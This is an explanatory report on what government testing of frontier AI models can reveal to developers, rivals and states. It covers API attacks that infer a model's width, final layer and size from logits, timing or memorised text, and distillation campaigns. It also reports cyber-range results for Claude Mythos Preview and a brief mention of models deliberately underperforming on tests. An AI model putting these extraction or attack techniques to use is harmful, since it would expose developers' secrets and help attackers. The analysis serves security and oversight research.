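# What government testing of AI models can reveal about developers' secrets and capabilities

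## What government testers see when they evaluate an AI model

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to measure what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold, often before the developer releases them. Britain began in November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States followed with an institute of its own. Testers usually work over a network connection, sending the model questions and tasks and receiving answers from the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and would let anyone who holds them run a copy.

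A developer that keeps its model's weights to itself prevents the simplest kind of theft, but the tester can still learn things that the developer's rivals, or other parts of the same government, would like to know. How much the tester learns depends on what the developer shares during the test, and any harm depends on where the results go afterwards.

### The main testers

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British science and technology ministry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. AISI does not ask for such power either, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not wish to mandate requirements.

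Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and also works through voluntary agreements, now with five rival developers. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer name. That name is consistent with a September 2026 executive order, described in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

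The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Unlike AISI, it has the legal power to demand access.

### One test, from agreement to public summary

The fullest public accounts of such testing come from developers. On the same day in September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* listed what each company had given the institutes. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that this material included non-public tools and details of safeguards. These accounts and the governments' notices are enough to follow a typical test through its stages.

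Government testing starts with an agreement. When the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that it would work with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Testers have almost no technical information at this stage, but the company and the institute both know what the government will test and what it may publish or pass on.

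Once the developer issues accounts and access keys, the institute knows that a particular model exists, what its developer calls it and roughly when it will ship. AISI began probing OpenAI's biological-misuse safeguards in May 2025, two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent (a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf) and three months before GPT-5. The list of models under test is also informative. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not name every model it had, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The keys are worth stealing, because anyone who has them can see what the tester sees.

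The developer may also supply a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Testers want this because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. It also let testers see real-time scores from its classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful prompts and answers. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance. It also let testers read the chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. At this stage the institute has material that no customer has, but nearly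 all of it concerns the safeguards. Neither company's list includes weights, training data or the internal design of the main model.

Testers then query the model. They put effort into elicitation, the prompting and tooling that bring out a model's best performance, and often wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI has argued that one advantage of state testers is that they can build national-security knowledge into their evaluations. But questions written with that knowledge go to the company's servers, and unless the two sides agree otherwise, the developer can read them and learn something about what the government fears.

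Testers store the model's answers as transcripts. AISI spent two years building the technical stack for its evaluations, including Inspect, an open-source framework that logs each run. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that transcripts of dangerous-capability tests can contain details about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods and weaknesses in safeguards. A developer can cancel an access key immediately, but it has no such control over transcripts a government has stored.

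After querying the model, the institute reports privately to the developer. AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Both sides then know the working attacks, and the institute also has a capability profile, with measurements of where the model is strong or weak. The attacks lose most of their value once the developer fixes the flaws, but the profile stays useful because developers won't fix a model's skill at chemistry as they would a flaw.

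The public summary comes last. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on a joint US-UK test from December 2024, gave a high-level overview, accompanied by a longer technical report. Other publications combine results from many models. AISI has reported, for instance, that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Anyone can read these publications, including rival developers and foreign governments.

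### Three levels of access

How much a tester could infer beyond what the developer means to share depends on the tester's level of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the outputs, such as an answer or a refusal. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The standard example is the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before they become probabilities. With white-box access, the tester sees everything, including the weights, and can, for example, inspect the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a prompt.

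One proposed framework pairs each level of access with a level of documentation, from minimal to comprehensive, and treats time as a separate dimension. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects at least 20 business days for most external evaluations. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short windows and shallow access limit what testers can learn about the developer's secrets, but also about the model's dangers. Deeper access reduces false negatives, where an evaluation misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

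The boundaries between these levels are not always clear. Charnock and colleagues treat a model's raw chain of thought as something a black-box tester may see, while other authors who use the three levels count it as grey-box access. Under the same taxonomy, seeing classifier responses directly is grey-box access, so the testers who worked with Anthropic in 2025 seem to have had black-box access to the main model and grey-box access to the filters around it. A developer can give white-box access without handing over the weights, by letting evaluators examine the model's internals through an interface or on site.

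### What the RUSI report counts as a risk

The most systematic attempt to identify what could go wrong at each level is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The report drew on three workshops and 39 experts, with funding from Google. It covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but explicitly excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so its ratings apply to AISI or CAISI only by analogy.

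Some of its risk categories concern damage to the developer's property. Model theft means acquiring a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by poisoning its data or removing its safety controls. A jailbreak bypasses the model's safeguards without altering the model. Other categories, familiar from ordinary computer security, are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the agreed period ends. The paper treats weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as an outcome of the other risks.

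Capability reconstruction is the category that matters most here. Hurel and colleagues define it as an adversary obtaining enough process knowledge (training methodology, data pipelines, techniques for aligning the model's behaviour) to replicate a model or develop a similar one. They rate each type of access's contribution to this threat as "high" if the access is a primary mechanism, "medium" if it meaningfully helps, and "low" if its contribution is indirect or limited.

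| What the evaluator can see | Rating for capability reconstruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from queries | Low | Probing can map abilities and fingerprint the model |
| Computing infrastructure | Low | Hardware needs become visible |
| Model internals, read-only | Medium | Design patterns become visible |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | They expose the model's abilities and the direction of development |
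| Training data | High | Methods and pipelines amount to a blueprint |

The report describes these ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Even so, the table suggests that an institute poses a small risk of this kind if it only sends queries, and a somewhat larger one if it keeps a library of results. The report gives evaluation data and results a high rating for accidental exposure.

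The reason given in the row on evaluation results doesn't fit the category. The category is about knowing how to build a model, but the reason is about knowing what a model can do. A rival who learns that a competitor's system scores 80% on a cyber test has learned something useful, but not how to match that score.

### Trade secrets and capability knowledge

A model's architecture, its training methods and the make-up of its training data fit the legal definition of a trade secret well. In the United States, and in the EU under a 2016 directive, a trade secret is roughly information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing trade secrets can bring criminal penalties. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over the company's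 AI supercomputing infrastructure.

Capability knowledge covers what a model can do, when it will be released and how it compares with others. A developer that learns a rival is about to release a model much better at programming can hurry its own release or move engineers to work on programming. A government can use the same information to decide what to buy, what to restrict and which foreign company to worry about.

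It is less clear whether test results count as trade secrets. A company's confidential scores for an unreleased model might well qualify. But after release, any paying customer can run much the same tests, and developers advertise their best results. The government also produced the scores, which may weaken a developer's claim that they are its own secret. Any protection probably ends around the launch. Results from a version with reduced safeguards are an exception, because outsiders can't easily reproduce them even after release. These results stay informative for longer, and they are also the ones a security agency would most like to have.

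### Four routes out, and the rules on officials

Information of either kind can leave a test in four ways:

- Inference from queries. A tester works out something that the developer never disclosed. With grey-box access, for instance, token probabilities can give away facts about a model's size and architecture.
- Publication. The institute prints its findings, and rivals and foreign states read them for nothing.
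- People and intrusion. Staff carry knowledge to their next job, or an outsider breaks in. Charnock and colleagues raise the milder case of evaluators who work for several developers and pass on know-how without meaning to.
- Onward use by the state. The institute gives its findings to other officials, who use them for purposes other than making the model safer.

Ordinary secrecy rules apply mainly to the people in the third route. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn at work, unless the law authorises it. Britain's Civil Service Code forbids officials to release official information without authority, even after they leave. The criminal penalties in the Official Secrets Act 1989 cover fields such as defence and intelligence, and so mostly do not apply to ordinary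 commercial information. The EU's treaties require its officials to keep professional secrets, even after they leave, and the AI Act adds a confidentiality duty that expressly protects trade secrets and source code.

An official who sells a file to a competitor plainly breaks these rules. They do much less about a former official who remembers which approach to a problem failed. They limit onward use even less, because they forbid *unauthorised* disclosure, and a briefing to another department will usually be authorised. Such briefings are part of the job. AISI says one purpose of its work with developers is to improve understanding of AI's risks within governments. NIST says its centre's tasks include assessing US and adversary systems and the state of international competition, and coordinating with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Testers may also be getting closer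 to policymakers. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

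## Experiments that recovered hidden model details from ordinary queries

Inference from queries is the one route, of the four by which information can leave a test, that researchers have tried in public. In March 2024 two teams independently showed that a customer could work out a hidden design detail of OpenAI's models by sending prompts and applying linear algebra to the replies. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, although most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

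Providers have since changed their interfaces, so neither attack would work in its original form on most of them. Both still matter for government testing because testers may get some of the access that customers have lost, and because newer methods start from the same mathematics.

### Why the outputs give away a model's width

A language model boils a prompt down to a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of that list is the model's hidden size, or width. In its last step the model multiplies the hidden vector by a large matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which produces one logit per token:

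logits = W × h

Here W is the matrix and h is the hidden vector. The vector's width is typically a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The model therefore turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one without adding information.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

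| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| runs | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| sleeps | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

An attacker sees only the last three columns, not W or the hidden vectors. Each column holds five numbers, and column C is exactly column B minus column A. Any fourth prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because every hidden vector with two entries is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker finds that only two columns are independent and concludes that the hidden size is two.

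On a real model, the attacker collects slightly more outputs than the model's width and looks for the point where new ones stop adding independent directions. Rounding errors blur that point, so both teams used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that ranks the independent directions in data by how much of the data each accounts for. The values drop sharply once the real directions run out. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their estimates for five of them were within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of the nominal 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

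If the toy model's owner doubled every entry of W and halved every hidden vector, the logits would stay the same. More generally, any reversible mixing of W's columns can be cancelled out by a matching change to the hidden vectors, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which version of W the developer holds.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Commercial interfaces did not return whole columns of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number, the logit bias, to chosen tokens' logits to favour or suppress them. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts every token by the same amount, so subtracting the reference's log-probability from another token's cancels the shift. Subtracting the known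 bias then leaves the true difference between their logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one column this way takes about 25,000 queries.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
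| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo sizes, and the team chose not to extract the final matrix of any model except ada and babbage.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width after spending under $1,000 on nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values of those outputs dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, which put an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would only raise the measured value. They then estimated that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of that width. Only the upper limit was measured, and the other two figures depend on what developers usually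 do. The total number of parameters could also be much larger if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token.

Neither team got any further into the model. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer, up to the mixing described above, and saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it, because those layers aren't linear. They learned nothing about the training data or method, and they saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Finlayson and colleagues likewise thought that a competitor couldn't use the width to improve its own model.

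Finlayson and colleagues also found that the space in which a model's outputs lie works as a signature, which may matter more to a government tester. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose makers released copies from many stages of training. An output fit the space of the copy that produced it, but not the spaces of the copies just before or after. If a model's logits change but the space doesn't, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A change in the space suggests that the developer retrained the whole model. An institute that received several pre-release copies of a model, with enough of their log-probabilities, could use this to track how the developer changed the model between copies.

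OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack costs about a tenth as much when a customer can combine logit bias with log-probabilities, so blocking that combination is an obvious defence. Removing logit bias altogether is a stronger defence, but customers use the feature to block words or control the form of an answer.

### What a restricted interface still reveals

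*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers showed a log-probability only for the token the model produced and no longer accepted biases. The paper's attack, NightVision, recovers the width anyway. It sends prompts that mix scripts, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. No token is especially likely to follow such a string, so the model's outputs spread across the vocabulary. The attacker repeats each prompt up to a million times and keeps the tokens that appear under many different prompts, which gives a filled-in table like the toy one.

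NightVision then uses response times to estimate the number of layers. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues model the time to a first reply as

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width. They fit β and α on open models whose designs are public, then solve for L. With L and d in hand, and the assumption that the model follows a common design, they can estimate the total number of parameters.

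The team tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average, but they were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when the attacker knew the width. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and the maximum budget was too small to reveal the width of some models with only 8 billion. The timing method also needs reference models on comparable equipment, and the team hasn't tested it across varied serving set-ups.

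The method is also expensive, taking between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method. At one dollar per million tokens, the median of about 400 billion would cost $400,000.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, the US government sponsored the work in whole or in part. The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, and every model in the study was open, so the study doesn't show a testing institute trying the method on a company.

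### Estimating size from what a model has memorised

Two methods from 2026 need only a model's text output. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated models' sizes by asking them for the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, and a larger model has more room to memorise them. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models of known size. To test it, Nikolić predicted each model's size from the other 18, and every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

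This relationship does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, so for them the method gives only a minimum size. In tests on 16 open models of this type, the minimum was always correct but often too low to be very useful. It was 86% of the true size for one model, but only 111 billion parameters for a Xiaomi model with a trillion. Among closed models, Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion.

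Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked about obscure facts instead, such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model has to store such facts because it can't reason its way to them, so the share of correct answers tracks the number of parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models, and its estimates have a 90% interval of roughly threefold in either direction. GPT-5.5 came out at about 4.7 trillion parameters (1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion). Claude Opus 4.6 came out at 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion). That agrees with Nikolić's minimum, but a competitor would learn little from a range that wide.

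Li's estimates also fall when a model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have only 236 billion parameters, far fewer than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A tester with a reduced-safeguard version might get a more accurate estimate. The improvement could be small, because many of the refusals are "I don't know" answers, and removing safeguards against misuse wouldn't necessarily change those.

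An older approach, used by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a model's size from its speed and price. Larger models need more computation for each token, which tends to make them slower and more expensive. Li reports that these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which hardware the provider uses or how many customers' requests it processes together. The method works even less well before release, when there may be no price and the test server may differ from the one customers will use.

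Other techniques identify a model or its ancestry. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that Li describes, correctly identifies which of 42 known model versions is behind an interface more than 95% of the time, but it can't estimate the size of an unknown model. Li's own test looks for wrong answers that two models share. If both give the same false answer to an obscure question, they probably share weights or a training history, because independent errors would rarely match. By this test, each point release after GPT-5 appears to be a substantial retraining of the previous model rather than a light adjustment.

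Legitimate testing can reveal clues about training data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists membership inference among the standard ways to check whether a model leaks private information. The tester looks for signs, such as unusual confidence, that a particular document was in the training set. An institute can learn from a positive result that a developer used a certain book or database, which may interest copyright lawyers as well as safety researchers. It would not learn the proportions in which the developer mixed its data, which are closer to a trade secret.

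### Distillation and the volume of a government test

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its architecture. Full output probabilities make the copying more efficient because they show how the original model ranked the alternatives, but the model's ordinary text output is enough.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilling its models, but it published no query count. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much any of the three companies gained from the exchanges.

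Government tests are not always tiny by comparison. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its longest cyber exercises, so ten attempts at one exercise could use a billion. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is more than DeepSeek's part of the alleged campaign, the smallest, which comes to 150 million tokens. The whole campaign comes to 16 billion.

However, the contents differ greatly. In a long cyber run, most of the tokens usually come from the model rereading its earlier work and its tools' output, and everything concerns one narrow task. Someone trying to copy a model would rather have a few hundred thousand varied questions with good answers. An institute also has no competing product to train, so distillation from a government test becomes a realistic worry only if the transcripts reach someone who does. Even then, they would mostly teach the skills the institute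 was testing, which may be the dangerous ones.

Judging by the same token counts, two of the other methods would fit unnoticed inside a normal evaluation. Nikolić's method needs 123,000 prompts but only a few million input tokens, and Li's test has fewer than 1,500 questions. An institute could run either in an afternoon. NightVision would be harder to run unnoticed because it uses a median of about 400 times as many tokens as those ten attempts.

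### What a tester gets that a customer does not

Customers often see only a summary of a model's chain of thought, or none of it. The raw version shows how the model breaks up a problem, which approaches it drops and how it checks its work, so it is better training material than a finished answer. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which suggests that the raw chain of thought would be valuable to anyone trying to copy a model.

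Testers have a good reason to ask for a model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it deliberately underperformed.

A reduced-safeguard version of a model also gives evaluators answers that no customer can get. Its transcripts could show how well the model plans a cyberattack, and a student model trained on them might acquire both the skill and the lack of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also raise the extreme case of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version directly to help carry out an attack.

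Special access can also improve estimates of a model's architecture. Nikolić had to leave out several prominent models because they were too expensive, limited the rate of queries or did not let customers switch off reasoning. A developer that wants a thorough test may lift all of these restrictions for an institute. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they note that an evaluator who also receives log-probabilities could repeat the kind of analysis Carlini and colleagues carried out.

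### Stored transcripts and the developer's own logs

Anyone who later reads an institute's transcripts can study the model without an account. The transcripts show which tasks the model completed, how many attempts it needed and, if the institute stored it, the model's reasoning. Mistakes shared with an earlier model may link the two. If the logs include response times and prompt lengths, a reader could also try to make a rough estimate of the number of layers.

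A reader could not run most of the attacks above using answers to ordinary test questions, because those questions don't produce the data the attacks need. Carlini and colleagues needed millions of queries with carefully chosen biases, and NightVision needs the same tokens to appear under thousands of strange prompts.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits are enough to predict, at better than chance, attributes not asked about in the query. An institute that deleted sensitive text from its records but kept the logits might therefore retain some of the sensitive information.

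Testing also gives the developer information about the government, because the institute's questions usually end up in the developer's logs. Biology questions written with help from government scientists show which steps towards a weapon the state considers difficult, and a cyber exercise may resemble a network that officials are worried about. The developer also sees the institute's prompting techniques and scaffolds, and can work out from the failures what the institute cannot measure.

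A developer that has read the questions can also train its next model on them, deliberately or because logged conversations end up in the training data. That model's score then rises even if it is no more capable, and the institute has to write new questions, which is slow when it needs cleared experts. Tlaie and Farrell argue for safeguards on remote evaluations that protect the evaluator as well as the developer's model.

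The developer's logs offer some protection, because some extraction attempts are conspicuous. No biology evaluation requires a million repetitions of a string of emoji and Braille. A developer that checked its logs would probably notice, and an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation would have a lot to lose. The text-only methods are much harder to spot, because a few hundred questions about minor museums could pass for a test of factual accuracy.

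### What an official tester could infer

University and company researchers produced all the published demonstrations described here. None involved a government tester using these methods on a model a developer supplied for evaluation, so what follows is an estimate of what such a tester could do with queries alone.

- Confidently: what the model can do and where it fails, including with its safeguards reduced. Fingerprinting can usually tell whether it is one of a set of known models. If the developer supplies log-probabilities along with logit bias, or complete logits, the tester can also find the exact width, detect retraining between copies and recover the final layer up to a mixing of its columns.
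- Roughly: the total number of parameters, to within about threefold either way, or only a minimum for some mixture-of-experts models. The number of layers is harder, because it takes response times and comparable reference equipment. Shared mistakes give a fair indication of whether a model descends from an earlier one, and membership tests can suggest that particular documents were in its training data.
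- Not at all, with any method described here: the weights below the final layer, the proportions of the training data, the order and settings of the training process, or the experiments that the developer tried and abandoned.

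## Britain's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview

Companies that cannot use a model can still read what a government institute publishes about it. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because few people outside Anthropic could use it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and presented its hacking skills as too dangerous for a public release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that the company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI had tested the model before the announcement. Less than two weeks after the announcement, it published the model's scores next to those of named competitors, and it published a second set in May.

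### How AISI tested the models

The April report, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two types of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

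Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On the way, the attacker has to steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so researchers can measure how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

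In the original experiments on this range, the model worked through a simple scaffold that let it alternate between reasoning and running commands. It could use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security work, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. It got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

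AISI's May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development.

| Model | AISI report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
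| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, got only five attempts at the full budget, so comparisons with them are less precise.

### What a rival or an intelligence analyst could learn

OpenAI's staff could see from the April report how far behind Anthropic they were. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.4, which AISI had also given ten attempts at the full budget, trailed both. The six-step gap between Anthropic's models is hard to interpret, though, because some steps are much harder than others, and a model can get stuck on one step even if it could have completed the rest.

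In published results, Anthropic led OpenAI on this range for only a few weeks before GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos checkpoint had. The two models were also close on the capture-the-flag challenges. With a small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest challenges on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI found that GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt without the budget limit.

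This parity would probably interest a foreign intelligence service more than the April ranking. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview. A service that couldn't get Anthropic's model could conclude from the May report that GPT-5.5 was a reasonable substitute. It would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards on the public version, and AISI's score doesn't measure how hard that would be.

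The comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints is more commercially sensitive. Outsiders normally see only the versions that a developer releases, so they can't tell how fast it improves a model between releases. A rival could learn from the May report that Anthropic had a stronger version of Mythos Preview and that this version had completed a range no model had completed before. AISI itself noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

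The rival would have had trouble measuring the improvement, because ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, Fisher's exact test (a standard check for small samples) gives a 37% probability of a gap at least as large as the one between three successes and six. The Cooling Tower completions make a real improvement more likely. But AISI didn't publish when Anthropic had trained either checkpoint, so the rival couldn't tell from the month or so between the reports how long the improvement took.

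Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI judged it a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. AISI did not connect the newer checkpoint with that release, but a competitor reading the May report could have guessed that Anthropic was preparing a stronger model.

The April report also described the limits of the result. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real companies use, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. An attacker could conclude that weak targets are the better choice, but attackers already know that. A rival developer could take the finding as a sign of where Anthropic's model still had trouble, though that information was soon out of date because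 the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower a month later.

### How the token budget changes the results

The May report mainly covered the pace of progress, which AISI measures with a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI bases the length of each capture-the-flag challenge on how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on just over a third of the challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

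In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend because its challenges had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. A developer or foreign government reading the report would learn that AISI's narrow tests could no longer measure the upper limit of the strongest models' abilities.

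AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. It had already warned in March, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. It did that work with Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber abilities. Around the start of July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave a fuller account of how much a small budget can hide:

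- Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber challenges only when they had at least 10 million tokens.
- No model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.
- For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.
- Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

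Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for judging danger. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between a low-budget score and a model's real ability widens as models improve. An official who relied on the low-budget score could approve a release without knowing what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

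Extra tokens don't always improve results. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

An attacker could use the same findings to decide how long to run an attack. Someone whose attack fails after 10 million tokens now has a reason to continue to 30 million or more. If each attempt at a network like The Last Ones has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 66%. At 60% per attempt, it is 94%. The odds would be lower against a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A capable attacker could also discover by experiment that larger token budgets help, since the same pattern appears on public software engineering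 benchmarks.

AISI's warning complicates confidentiality, because a thorough test with a budget of 100 million tokens can leave forty times as much material in the institute's records as one capped at 2.5 million. Those records would include successful attacks that a small budget would never have revealed.

### What AISI added to Anthropic's account

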